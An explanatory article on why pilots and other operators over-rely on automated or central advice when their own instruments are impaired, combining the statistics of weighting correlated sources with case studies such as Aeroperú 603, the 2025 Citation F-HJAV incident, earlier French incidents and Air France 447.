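# Operator over-reliance on automated and central advice when their own instruments are impaired

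## When it makes sense to trust advice over your own instruments

Pilots, ship navigators and the operators of pipelines and power grids work from two kinds of information. They observe some of it themselves, by looking out of a window or reading a gauge they control. The rest reaches them as advice, such as an altitude from an air traffic controller, a storm track from a forecast office, or a warning or proposed valve setting from a computer. When a gauge fails, or when fog, darkness or radio interference stops them from observing for themselves, operators rely more on the advice. They are usually right to do so. A controller with a working radar, for example, knows more about an aircraft's position than a pilot in cloud does. Operator over-reliance means relying on advice too much. In 1996, the crew of Aeroperú Flight 603 asked a controller for their altitude, but the controller's figure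 came from the aircraft's own failed sensors.

Whether an operator was foolish to follow advice that turned out to be wrong depends on how accurate the advice normally was, how bad the operator's own instruments had become, and whether one fault could have corrupted both. These factors are easy to overlook in hindsight. Elementary statistics gives fairly exact answers about how each one matters, provided the terms are clear.

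### Terms

Advice here means any reading, warning, forecast or recommendation that comes from a computer or a central service and leaves the decision to the operator. Own sensing is what the operator can observe directly or through instruments they control. It is impaired when it is missing, noisy, biased or known to be unreliable. Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy and independence justify. Independence matters as much as accuracy, because even a service with an excellent record adds nothing when its figures come from the operator's own broken instrument.

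Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. Both happen, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) started from that fact in *A Framework of Automation Use*. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. This distinction is useful when sensing is impaired, because a pilot with a dead altimeter may distrust the controller's altitude figure but have nothing else to fly by. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. They also use "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes one function of a system from another. An operator whose trust has low functional specificity will accept everything on a screen because most of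 it has been right.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In the standard synthesis, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They attributed it largely to attention, because a busy operator looks less often at the raw data behind the advice, or looks without taking it in.

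The bias leads to commission errors, in which an operator acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which an operator misses a problem because the automated system did not report it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies both terms to AI systems and takes its omission cases from driving. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and neither it nor the driver, who was watching a film, braked.

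That driver could have looked up, but an operator with impaired sensing often has no similar way to check the advice. Following wrong advice is evidence of bias only if the operator had other evidence or could reasonably have obtained it. If no such evidence existed, following the advice may have been the best decision available, even though it was a commission error.

### How much weight advice deserves

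Suppose a pilot has an altimeter reading and a controller's figure for the same altitude. Each is right on average, each has some random error, and the two errors have nothing to do with each other. The pilot blends them, giving the advice a weight $w$ and the altimeter the remaining $1-w$. If $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation of the pilot's own error (roughly its typical size) and $\sigma_a$ that of the advice, the variance of the blend is

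$$w^2\sigma_a^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_o^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_a^2}.$$

The best weight on advice is the variance of the operator's own estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the advice. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace this result to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on economic forecasts.

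If an altimeter has an error of 100 feet and the controller's advice has an error of 200 feet, the best weight on the advice is 10,000 / 50,000, or 0.2. The pilot should mostly believe the altimeter, but combining it with the advice reduces the error to about 89 feet. If the altimeter's error then grows to 400 feet, the weight on the advice should rise fourfold to 160,000 / 200,000, or 0.8, even though the advice is no more accurate than before.

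A pilot who kept the old weight of 0.2 after the altimeter deteriorated would have an error of about 322 feet, against 179 feet at the best weight. Giving the advice a weight of 0.8 while the altimeter is still good produces an error of 161 feet, which is worse than ignoring the controller altogether. If the errors are independent, advice improves on the operator's own reading at any weight below twice the best one. That limit is 0.4 with the healthy altimeter and 1.6 with the degraded one, so when the altimeter is degraded, even following the controller completely, a weight of 1, is more accurate than relying on the altimeter alone.

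It also follows that giving independent advice some weight always helps, however good the operator's own instrument is. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) similarly concludes that an expert gains from listening to a group unless the expert severely underestimates their own accuracy compared with the group's.

Pilots don't know these standard deviations in flight. Forecasters have the same difficulty and often settle for a plain average, which Wang and colleagues report is surprisingly hard to beat with weights estimated from past data. This habit is riskier for operators, because a plain average of two independent readings beats the better one only while the larger standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times the smaller. The ratio is well above that in both altimeter examples, so averaging is worse than using the better source alone. An operator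 therefore needs to know which source has become unreliable, even without knowing the exact weights.

The formula also treats an error of 500 feet too high the same as an error of 500 feet too low. Over mountains, one is more dangerous than the other, and a pilot who doubts both readings does well to climb before working out which to believe. Wang and colleagues describe research showing that the best weights change when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

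### When the errors go together

Independence was the generous assumption. Two altitude readings may both depend on the same pressure measurement, and two forecasts may start from the same satellite data. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, the best weight on the advice becomes

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_o^2-\rho\,\sigma_o\sigma_a}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_a^2-2\rho\,\sigma_o\sigma_a}.$$

The university course notes *Combination of Forecasts* prove this by the same method as before. In the second altimeter example, with errors of 400 and 200 feet and a correlation of 0.5, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal 120,000. The advice therefore gets a weight of exactly 1, and the pilot's own reading gets a weight of zero.

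Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that this happens whenever the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 200/400, or 0.5. One of their examples explains why. If the altimeter's error is the advice's error plus independent noise with a standard deviation of about 346 feet, the correlation is 0.5 and the altimeter adds no information about the true altitude to what the advice already provides.

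| Own error (feet) | Advice error (feet) | Correlation | Best weight on advice | Error of the blend (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 0.2 | 89 |
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 0.8 | 179 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 200 |

The roles are reversed in the third row, where a pilot with a good altimeter gains nothing from listening to the controller, even though the controller's figure is no less accurate than in the first row. The rule that giving advice some weight always helps does not hold when the two sources are not independent.

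At still higher correlations, the formula gives one source a negative weight. With errors of 400 and 200 feet and a correlation of 0.7, the weight on the advice is about 1.18 and on the altimeter about −0.18. Both readings probably err in the same direction, and the altimeter by more, so the true altitude probably lies on the far side of the advice from the altimeter reading. Operators should not use negative weights in practice, because Radchenko and colleagues found that in this region small mistakes in estimating the correlation produce large swings in the weight.

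Adding more sources helps little when their errors are correlated. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models teams of people and AI agents, gives the variance of the average of $n$ equally accurate sources as $\sigma^2[\rho+(1-\rho)/n]$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each source's error and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two sources' errors. If ten independent sources each have a typical error of 200 feet, their average has a typical error of 63 feet. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 148 feet, and adding more sources cannot bring it below 141 feet.

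The same work covers a less visible form of dependence, which occurs when a person sees the advice before forming a supposedly separate view. If the person moves 60% of the way towards the agent's answer and the team then averages the two answers equally, the agent's original answer gets 80% of the weight. That happens to be the right amount if the person's error is 400 feet and the agent's is 200 feet. It is far too much if the two are equally accurate, and a colleague who receives only the average cannot tell how it was produced.

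### Blocked sensors and old advice

A blocked sensor can produce a steady error, unlike the random scatter discussed so far. An altimeter estimates height from the outside air pressure, which it measures through small openings in the fuselage. If tape or ice seals those openings, the trapped air keeps the needle close to the height at which the blockage occurred. The reading may be steady but wrong by thousands of feet, so an operator who judges an instrument by its steadiness would trust it when they shouldn't.

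This is bias, which the weighting formula does not cover. Suppose the altimeter still has a 100-foot scatter but reads 1,000 feet too high. The formula still gives the advice a weight of 0.2, so the blended estimate is 800 feet too high. Radchenko and colleagues give a version with extra terms for bias. If the controller is unbiased, this version raises the weight on the advice to about 0.96 and leaves a bias of about 38 feet. An operator who knew the size of the bias could subtract it. For one who knows only that a large bias is possible, *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* suggests counting the uncertainty about the bias as part of the variance, which also moves the weight sharply towards the advice.

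A shared source is a sensor or data feed that both the operator's reading and the advice depend on. If one fault in it adds the same 1,000-foot bias to both, the extra terms cancel and the best weight returns to 0.2, as if there were no fault. The blend is still 1,000 feet too high at any weight.

Stale advice is another kind of bias. It was right at an earlier moment, but its age isn't obvious when it arrives. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, an altitude reading that is 40 seconds old is 1,000 feet too high, even if the radar measured it accurately.

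Large faults require different reasoning as well as different weights. Suppose the altimeter shows 2,000 feet and the controller reports 10,000. A weight of 0.8 on the advice yields 8,400 feet, an altitude that neither source supports. Perception researchers face the same problem in studying how the brain combines sight and sound. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* points out that models of optimal weighting assume all the signals have one underlying cause, and offer no principled account of what to do when the signals are inconsistent. According to *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, the way to combine signals has to depend on what the observer infers about their causes. The pilot likewise has to ask whether one of the readings is faulty before asking how to blend them. Two healthy, independent readings with errors of 100 and 200 feet would typically differ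 by about 224 feet. A gap of 8,000 feet indicates a fault, and the pilot must then find out which source is wrong.

### What agreement is worth

When two readings differ, the operator at least has a warning. Matching readings are riskier because their value depends almost entirely on where they come from.

Say the pilot has reason to think there is a 50% chance that the altimeter is wrong, and asks for a second reading. An independent source will match the altimeter 95% of the time if the altimeter is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. The readings match. Of the two ways this could have happened, one had a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the other 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the chance that the altimeter is wrong is now

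$$\frac{0.025}{0.025+0.475}=0.05 .$$

One matching reading from an independent source has cut the risk from 50% to 5%. The pilot would hear the same number from a source that merely copies the altimeter, but a copy matches whether the altimeter is right or wrong. Both probabilities are then 0.5 × 1, so the chance of error stays at 50%.

A second independent match would lower the risk of error to about 0.3%, but more copies would not reduce it at all. In practice, the operator is often unsure whether a source is independent or a copy, and even modest doubt means that a match lowers the risk much less. If the second source has a 20% chance of being a copy, a match leaves a 20% chance of error, four times the 5% for a source known to be independent. If the chance of a copy is 50%, the remaining risk is 35%.

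An independent check is evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason as the advice. It does not have to be precise. For example, a glimpse of lights on the ground gives a pilot only a very rough idea of altitude, but it is not affected when the aircraft's pressure openings are sealed.

### Why operators might defer too much

People tend to give advice too little weight rather than too much. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, who made a numerical estimate, received someone else's and could then revise their own. They moved 37% of the way towards neutrally described advice, whereas averaging two comparable estimates would have meant moving 50%. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with artificial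 advisers. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an adviser's answer and gave a final one. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the right weight for their advice was 0.5. Participants gave it 0.36, and stayed below 0.5 even with an adviser built to be clearly better than they were.

Those participants could see the dots and learned the right answer after every trial. An operator with a failed instrument has neither advantage. Researchers have proposed several reasons why such an operator might err in the other direction, and experiments have since tested some of them.

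The most obvious cause of over-reliance is lost self-confidence. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people discounted advice less when they were less confident in their own estimates. Up to a point, this is consistent with the weighting formula. But operators may also lose confidence in instruments that the fault doesn't affect. A pilot who has caught one gauge misreading may stop trusting the whole panel, including instruments that share nothing with the broken one.

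Checking also takes time and effort, and can add risk. A check is worthwhile when the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal the error and by the harm this would prevent, outweighs the time, effort and risk involved. When advice fails once in ten thousand times, skipping the check is often sensible, and operators who repeatedly skip it form a habit. Impaired sensing makes checking harder, because operators can no longer settle the matter with a quick glance, and slower checks take attention away from flying the aircraft.

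Parasuraman and Manzey list this preference for the least effort among the causes of automation bias. They also list authority, meaning that people think automated aids can analyse better than they can. Labels alone have some effect of this kind. In Bailey and colleagues' data, people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser whose description suggested poor advice and 48% of the way towards one whose description suggested good advice. Zonca and colleagues' participants gave extra weight to advisers who expressed more confidence on average, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. A digital altitude read out in a calm voice has both authority and apparent confidence, whether or not the sensor is working.

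Parasuraman and Manzey also cite shared responsibility as a factor. People tend to put less effort into a task when others are working on it, and an operator may treat the computer as another person sharing the work. When a central service gives the advice, the controller may assume that the crew are watching their instruments, while the crew assume that the controller would notice a bad figure.

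Finally, agreement can reassure people. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) proposed that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, yet draw some confidence from agreement among opinions that depend on one another. In their experiments, participants judged more accurately from independent opinions but felt surer of judgments based on dependent ones. Knowing that a true consensus is more believable than a false one may not protect people much. Yousif and colleagues (2019) observed what they call an illusion of consensus even in people who had just said so.

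Agreement can also distort an operator's opinion of a source over months or years. According to *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people who never learn the right answers can still rank advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. This works tolerably well when the errors are independent, but it can favor a system that copies the operator's own data. If an operator is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an independent adviser who is right on 90% will agree with the operator on 74%. The copying system will agree on all of them and so rank higher, even though it is right on only 80%.

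## Advice computed from the instrument that had failed

A pilot who doubts an altimeter can ask an air traffic controller, whose screen shows an altitude for nearly every airliner. The controller answers within seconds and is usually right. But the aircraft normally measures that altitude itself and sends it to the ground by radio. If the measurement is wrong, the controller reads the same wrong altitude back to the crew, who may mistake it for an independent reading.

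### From the static port to the radar screen

An altimeter measures the outside air pressure, called static pressure, through openings in the fuselage called static ports. Measuring airspeed also requires a pitot tube, which faces into the airflow. The pressure in the tube is the static pressure plus an amount that depends on the aircraft's speed. The airspeed indicator subtracts the static pressure to work out the speed, so a blocked static port corrupts the airspeed reading as well as the altitude reading.

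On modern aircraft, the pressures go to an air data computer, which converts them into corrected numbers and sends these to the pilots' displays, the autopilot and the transponder. The transponder is a radio that replies to signals from ground radar. In a setting called Mode C, the reply includes the altitude from the air data computer, which appears beside the aircraft's symbol on the controller's screen. The radar measures position independently, from the direction and timing of the reply, and calculates ground speed from the change in position. Of the position, ground speed and altitude that a controller sees, only the altitude is therefore copied from the aircraft's own instruments.

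Most airliners and business jets have at least two air data systems, one for each pilot, and a standby altimeter. The active transponder takes its altitude from only one of these air data systems. If the pilots' altimeters disagree and the crew ask a controller which is right, the controller's figure will match the altimeter on the transponder's side whether or not that altimeter is working, so the match doesn't make it any more likely to be right.

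Several safety systems use the same transponder altitude. One alerts controllers when an aircraft is too close to the ground, another alerts them when two aircraft are converging, and a third warns pilots about nearby traffic. A single bad altitude can disable all three. The ground-proximity warning in the cockpit instead uses a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the surface and times the echo. Albright, in *case study aeroperu 603*, notes that most radio altimeters display a height only within 2,500 feet of the surface. Pilots in cruise therefore have no reading from the one altimeter that a pressure fault cannot affect.

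### Aeroperú Flight 603

Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1996, a Boeing 757 took off from Lima for Santiago with 61 passengers and nine crew. Maintenance staff had put masking tape over the static ports before polishing the lower fuselage, and nobody had taken it off. The captain missed the tape on his inspection. It was about 15 feet above the ground and the same color as the metal around it.

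Investigators recovered three left-hand ports, all taped. According to Ladkin (1996), they had not found the right-hand ones by November 1996. Ladkin pointed out that all three of the aircraft's supposedly independent pressure systems, including the standby, drew air from both sides of the fuselage, so tape on one side was enough to degrade them all.

The altimeters stuck seconds after take-off. They later began to move again, which made the fault harder to recognize. Fear of Landing's *“It must be fictitious!” Aeroperu 603* attributes the movement to a partial blockage. If so, the pressure behind the tape would have lagged behind the outside pressure. It would have been too high during the climb, making the altimeters and airspeed indicators read low, and too low during the descent, making both read high. The crew did see their airspeed fall to zero while climbing and rise alarmingly on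 the way down.

The first officer began asking the controller for help about four minutes into the flight. Albright's transcript of the cockpit recording includes the controller's answers.

| Local time | Altitude from the controller (feet) | Evidence in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 00:46 | 4,000 | The first officer had asked whether they were at 4,000 feet |
| 00:47 | 7,000 | The altimeter showed 7,000 feet |
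| 00:50 | 12,000 | The altimeter showed 12,000 feet. Airspeed was 230 knots, against 310 knots over the ground by radar |
| 00:58 | 10,700 | Airspeed was 350 knots, against 280 knots over the ground by radar |
| 01:03 | 10,000 | The crew believed they were at 10,000 feet, but the terrain warning was sounding |
| 01:10 | 9,700 | The altimeter showed 9,700 feet, but the terrain warning was sounding |

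Some of the early figures were probably not far wrong. An *Aviation Week* report that Ladkin quotes said the aircraft climbed to 13,000 feet before it turned back. The controller's answers may also have seemed like independent measurements because the radar readings lagged slightly behind the altimeter. Just before the 7,000-foot exchange, the controller had reported 6,000 feet. The first officer replied that the altimeter showed 7,000, and within seconds the controller said the aircraft was reaching that level.

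During the descent, the overspeed alarm sounded and the control columns began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling. The two warnings could hardly both be true. The stall warning was the one to believe, because it relies on vanes that sense the angle of the airflow and does not use the static ports. The first officer thought they were stalling, but the captain called the warning fictitious.

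Starting at 01:02:44, the ground-proximity system sounded the warning "too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. The first officer told the controller, who answered that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and over the sea. The altitude was a copy of the aircraft's own false reading. The radar had measured the position independently and correctly, but the position also made the warning seem false, because there was apparently no terrain to hit over water. According to *Fear of Landing*, the captain had thought they might have strayed over the foothills of the Andes. But the warning does not depend on location. Albright found in the manual for a later version of the system that it sounds below a height of 500 to 1,000 feet, depending on speed, over land or water.

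According to SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official Peruvian report, the investigators thought the captain took the ground-proximity warnings to be false because they contradicted his altimeter, whose reading the controller had confirmed several times. They had to infer this from a voice recording because the captain had died, but the recording fits their explanation well. The first officer checked with the controller again whenever the warnings worried him, and each answer supported the altimeter.

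He asked for the last time at 01:10:13. The controller replied that the aircraft was at 9,700 feet, and the first officer objected that the terrain warning was still sounding. The left wing and engine struck the water 39 seconds after the reply. The aircraft rose a few hundred feet, rolled over and crashed, killing all 70 people on board. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996* gives the aircraft's speed at the first impact as about 260 knots. The captain's instruments showed 9,500 feet and 450 knots.

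One pressure error explains both readings. Standard air pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals at sea level and 710 at 9,500 feet, the altitude the altimeter showed. At 260 knots near the sea, the pressure in a pitot tube is about 1,127 hectopascals. Subtracting the true static pressure of 1,013 leaves 114, which corresponds to 260 knots. Subtracting 710 instead leaves 417, which corresponds to about 475 knots, close to what the captain saw. He had asked how the aircraft could fly so fast while descending with its engines at idle. The false airspeed was a sign that the aircraft was far lower than the altimeter showed.

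The crew had good evidence against the altimeter. Tests after the accident showed that the radio altimeters and ground-proximity system had been working normally. Radar gave a ground speed of 220 knots when the cockpit showed an airspeed of 370, and the two should have been similar on a calm night so low over the sea. The official report blamed the missed tape first, then the captain for not following the ground-proximity procedure or noticing the radio altimeters, and the first officer for not insisting more forcefully. The official findings contradict an early press account, summarized by Ladkin, that is kinder to the crew. In that account, they were flying home on the radio altimeter at 1,500 feet until the captain descended because of the controller's figure.

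By the definition used earlier, this was over-reliance, since the pilots gave a copied figure more weight than several independent signals. But they had to pick out those signals from among false warnings about overspeed, the rudder and the trim, while flying by hand in the dark. They also tried to get an independent check at 00:59, when the first officer asked whether another aircraft could come and guide them. The controller found a Boeing 707 that was about to depart. According to *Fear of Landing*, it was 15 minutes away, but Flight 603 hit the sea 11 minutes after the request.

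The official report does not list the controller among the causes. It does recommend training in which controllers play the part of the pilot, so that they learn which information could mislead a crew.

### F-HJAV, March 2025

Nearly three decades later, the pilots of a Cessna Citation business jet over France made a similar mistake and survived. The jet, registered F-HJAV, left Limoges for Paris–Le Bourget on 14 March 2025 with two pilots and two passengers. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Preliminary report concerning the Serious incident to the CESSNA Citation 525 CJ1* (2025).

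The captain's display used air data computer 1 and the co-pilot's used computer 2. The standby altimeter was connected to the co-pilot's pressure system but bypassed the computer. The active transponder took its altitude from computer 1. In later ground tests, computer 1 gave wrong altitudes even after technicians swapped the two computers' positions, so the fault seems to have been in the computer, whereas at Lima it was in the ports.

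On the ground, all three altimeters had read about 1,290 feet, close to the airport's elevation of 1,300 feet. By about 6,000 feet in the climb, the two main displays differed by roughly 1,000 feet and the standby showed a third value. The pilots decided to continue climbing and deal with the problem in cruise. At about 10,000 feet an amber caution appeared, and the co-pilot turned to the relevant checklist. Its steps were to compare the three altimeters, identify the faulty one and stop using its computer, but it included no method for identifying which was faulty.

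By the pilots' account, in cruise the captain's altimeter read 18,000 feet, the co-pilot's read 12,600, and the standby read 600 to 1,200 feet more than the co-pilot's. The two lower readings were fairly close, so a majority vote would have gone against the captain's side, though not decisively, because those two altimeters shared a pressure system. The pilots concluded only that all three disagreed.

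At around 18:11 they told the controller they had an altimeter problem and asked for confirmation that they were at flight level 180, or 18,000 feet on the standard pressure setting. The controller confirmed it. The aircraft's altitude according to its satellite navigation system was 15,650 feet. Differences in air pressure that day accounted for only one or two hundred feet of the gap.

The crew might have discovered that the controller's altitude figure was copied from their own equipment by switching to the jet's second transponder, which was connected to computer 2, and asking again. The figure should then have changed to match the co-pilot's altimeter.

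The captain also looked for a satellite altitude, which would have been independent of the air data system. The navigation unit did not show it on its default page, and he mistook a pressure altitude on the same unit for the satellite altitude. He later said he had not thought to check the tablet he carried for charts and documents.

The crew also compared their predicted and actual times of arrival at 18,000 feet. The times differed by a minute, and the crew concluded that the co-pilot's altimeter was wrong. The comparison was reasonable because the aircraft's rate of climb does not depend on the altimeter, but it was too coarse. The jet had taken about 14 minutes to reach an indicated 18,000 feet, an average of about 1,200 feet a minute. At that rate, an error of 2,350 feet would change the arrival time by only about two minutes. The result made the co-pilot's 12,600 feet look unlikely,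 but it could not establish that 18,000 was right. The crew were choosing between the two displays, and the satellite altitude was thousands of feet from both.

The crew then set both displays to use computer 1. The two screens now agreed because they had the same source. When the flight passed to another control centre at about 18:16, the crew reported flight level 180 and did not mention the altimeter problem.

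The autopilot was holding the altitude that computer 1 supplied, so as the error kept growing, the aircraft sank while the display stayed at 18,000 feet. By 18:28 the satellite altitude had fallen to 12,600 feet. Controllers then cleared the jet down to 12,000 feet and later to 9,000. At about 18:35 the pilots thought they had levelled off at 9,000 feet, but they were at about 3,000 and descending at about 270 feet a minute. The co-pilot was struggling to reach the next controller by radio, and the captain was preparing for the arrival. The cloud below them was thin, but low sun reflecting off it reduced the captain's view of the ground.

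Seven minutes later the radio altimeter came on, to the captain's surprise, and then the terrain warning sounded. The jet was about 700 feet above the ground and, at its earlier rate of descent, would have hit it in less than three minutes. The captain disconnected the autopilot, added power and flew by looking outside. The co-pilot, still busy with the radio, did not hear the warning.

Moments after the altimeter had nearly caused a fatal crash, the crew again asked a controller for their altitude. The controller said 9,600 feet. The pilots replied that they seemed to be lower, and the controller then explained for the first time that the figure came from their own transponder and that they should not use it. They landed safely at 18:58, but the controller's screen still showed the aircraft at 13,000 feet afterwards.

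The jet also put people in other aircraft at risk, flying at high speed close to several light aircraft during its last twenty minutes. Neither the controllers' collision alarms nor those in any of the aircraft could have given a reliable warning, because they were all using the false altitude.

By July 2026, the BEA had not issued a final report, and its *Serious incident to the Cessna 525 registered F-HJAV operated by Valljet* listed the investigation as half complete, with the facts collected and validated. The preliminary report does not rule out an intermittent second fault on the co-pilot's side, because the ground tests did not reproduce the standby readings the crew described.

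### The earlier French incidents

The BEA had already investigated three similar cases. In June 2010, a leaking static pressure line on a Pilatus PC-12, a single-engine turboprop, made its altimeter read too low. The pilot was cleared to fly at 27,000 feet but was at 29,000, the same level as an Air France Airbus. The Airbus crew saw the Pilatus and swerved. They estimated that the aircraft passed 15 to 30 meters apart horizontally and about 100 feet apart vertically. The Pilatus crew had noticed conflicting speed readings, but the BEA concluded that the altitude on the controllers' screens kept everyone from looking further.

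In August 2020, the pilot of another Citation saw conflicting altitudes and speeds after leaving Le Bourget. According to FlightGlobal, he told the controller which display he intended to trust, and she replied that her radar data supported his choice, but that display was wrong. She later instructed him to descend to 1,500 feet when her radar showed close to 3,000 feet and the aircraft was actually at about 1,300 feet, in cloud. A terrain warning sounded. Investigators later found an insect and sand in a static port.

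The BEA described the 2020 case as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. This fits the conversation, but it makes the problem sound mainly psychological. Even a pilot without this bias would have drawn the same conclusion if they did not know where the radar altitude came from.

The third case, in January 2022, involved a Citation belonging to Valljet, which also operated F-HJAV. According to BEA's *Serious incident between the Cessna Citation 525 CJ registered F-HGPG* (2023), near the end of a climb to 27,000 feet the pilots found that their altimeters disagreed. They asked the controller what altitude he could see, "to get a rough idea". He answered 26,300, which matched the captain's faulty altimeter. The co-pilot's altimeter showed more than 28,000, and the standby showed close to the same. The crew nevertheless climbed further, until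 the captain's altimeter read 27,000.

Nearly six minutes after that first question, the captain told the controller that the altimeters were inconsistent and that they were probably higher than the transponder indicated. The controller warned of an airliner that was, in theory, 1,000 feet above them. It passed 665 feet below them and 1.5 nautical miles away, and no collision alarm sounded. The crew later found that their satellite altitude matched the altitude shown on the co-pilot's side.

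The head of the control room then asked the French military's air operations centre for the aircraft's altitude. The centre gave a figure of 23,400 feet, but it had no independent measurement to add to what the controllers already had. It also reported a wrong altimeter setting, which the controllers had to check with the crew.

The cause of the 2022 fault remains uncertain, but the most likely explanation is that water froze at a low point in a hose. AIN's *Citation’s Erroneous Altitude Data Led to Near-collision* (2023) reports that the same aircraft had shown the fault in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

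In all four French incidents, the altitude on the controller's screen came from the faulty side. The BEA selected these incidents because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often pilots and controllers resolve such faults correctly. If the transponder is on the healthy side, the controller confirms the right altimeter and nobody has reason to write a report. Crews who have had that experience may well trust a check with the controller more than they should.

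### A rule for controllers, and why they forgot it

France's air navigation service, the DSNA, introduced a rule against this in July 2010 in response to the Pilatus near-collision. When a pilot expresses doubt about the aircraft's altitude, controllers must tell the crew that a cross-check cannot resolve the doubt. They must also keep other aircraft away horizontally, since vertical separation is unreliable when one altitude is unknown, and ask the pilot to stop transmitting altitude. In August 2024, a new version of the directive added a special transponder code to alert other control centres and the military.

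The rule was therefore in force in 2020, 2022 and 2025. The two controllers who handled F-HJAV in cruise had received and read both the new directive and a February 2025 briefing on the 2022 near-collision. They told investigators they could not remember the contents of either and received too many documents to absorb them all.

The controllers also mistook the question for a routine one. The crew had mentioned an altimeter problem, but the pilot sounded calm and nothing unusual appeared on the screen. The rule applies only when a controller hears doubt, and pilots often ask for confirmation in much the same tone whether or not they are worried. The 2022 crew's request for a rough idea was just as easy to misjudge.

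A quick reference card at the controller's desk, which the BEA had recommended after the 2022 incident, might have helped. By June 2025, three of France's five en-route control centres had such a card, as did eight of the 23 other units that the DSNA surveyed. The centre that confirmed flight level 180 did not have one. The DSNA had also planned by spring 2024 to distribute teaching material explaining where radar altitudes come from, but published it in February 2025, about a month before the 2025 incident.

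Practical training seems to have worked better than written guidance. The approach controller who told F-HJAV's crew to disregard the radar altitude remembered a July 2024 training course that had included a similar case and a simulator exercise. He stopped giving altitudes and kept other aircraft away horizontally. Even so, he had first answered the crew's question with an altitude, and he did not ask them to turn off the altitude transmission. He also had a stronger cue than his colleagues, because the pilots told him that the ground looked too close. One controller's recollection is weak evidence for simulator training, but it suggests that a useful exercise would have to teach controllers to withhold an altitude shown on their screen, even when a pilot asks for it.

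After the 2022 incident, Valljet had also added a procedure for unreliable altimeters, with steps that pilots were supposed to know by heart. It required them to disconnect the autopilot, tell controllers that their altitude was unreliable, ask for horizontal separation and compare the altimeters with the satellite altitude. F-HJAV's pilots said they had never heard of the procedure and that the company had not taught them those steps. The checklist they used did not mention it.

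In 2010 the BEA recommended that manufacturers write procedures for doubtful altitude readings. By the time it repeated the recommendation after the 2020 incident, only Pilatus had done so. In April 2025 the FAA, the American regulator, agreed that the Citation's procedures could be clearer, but it saw no unsafe condition that required mandatory action.

### Air France 447

Computers can also give advice based on a failed sensor's readings, without a controller in between. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris over the Atlantic at night. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. AeroWeb-fr (2026) reported that in May 2026 an appeal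 court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter.

The advice came from the flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's attitude indicator that show where to point the aircraft to follow the path calculated by the guidance computer. On Flight 447 the bars disappeared when the airspeed readings diverged, as designed, but they came back several times. According to a European safety directive of December 2010, the bars could reappear after such a failure once two airspeed readings were similar again, even if both were wrong. The computer used agreement between readings as a sign of accuracy, but ice can affect several pitot tubes in the same way.

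When the flight director bars reappeared, they could use the aircraft's current rate of climb as the new target. Flight 447 was already climbing too steeply, so following the bars would have meant keeping the nose up.

The BEA's final report, published in 2012, concluded that the flight director may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. The report listed this among several possible reasons they did not respond to the stall warning. Others were that the crew may have mistaken the stall for overspeed and that earlier brief warnings could have seemed false. The BEA also recommended reviewing the logic that made the flight director's bars reappear.

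How much the bars mattered is still uncertain. The flight recorder did not store their position or capture the displays on the right-hand side, where the co-pilot at the controls was sitting. Investigators had to reconstruct what he probably saw, and they could not know whether he was following the bars. The bars are also unlikely to have started the climb. He pulled the nose up within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, and the bars could set a climb as their target only once the aircraft was climbing, so at most they encouraged him to continue.

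## Wrong instructions from air traffic control: Überlingen 2002 and Paris 2022

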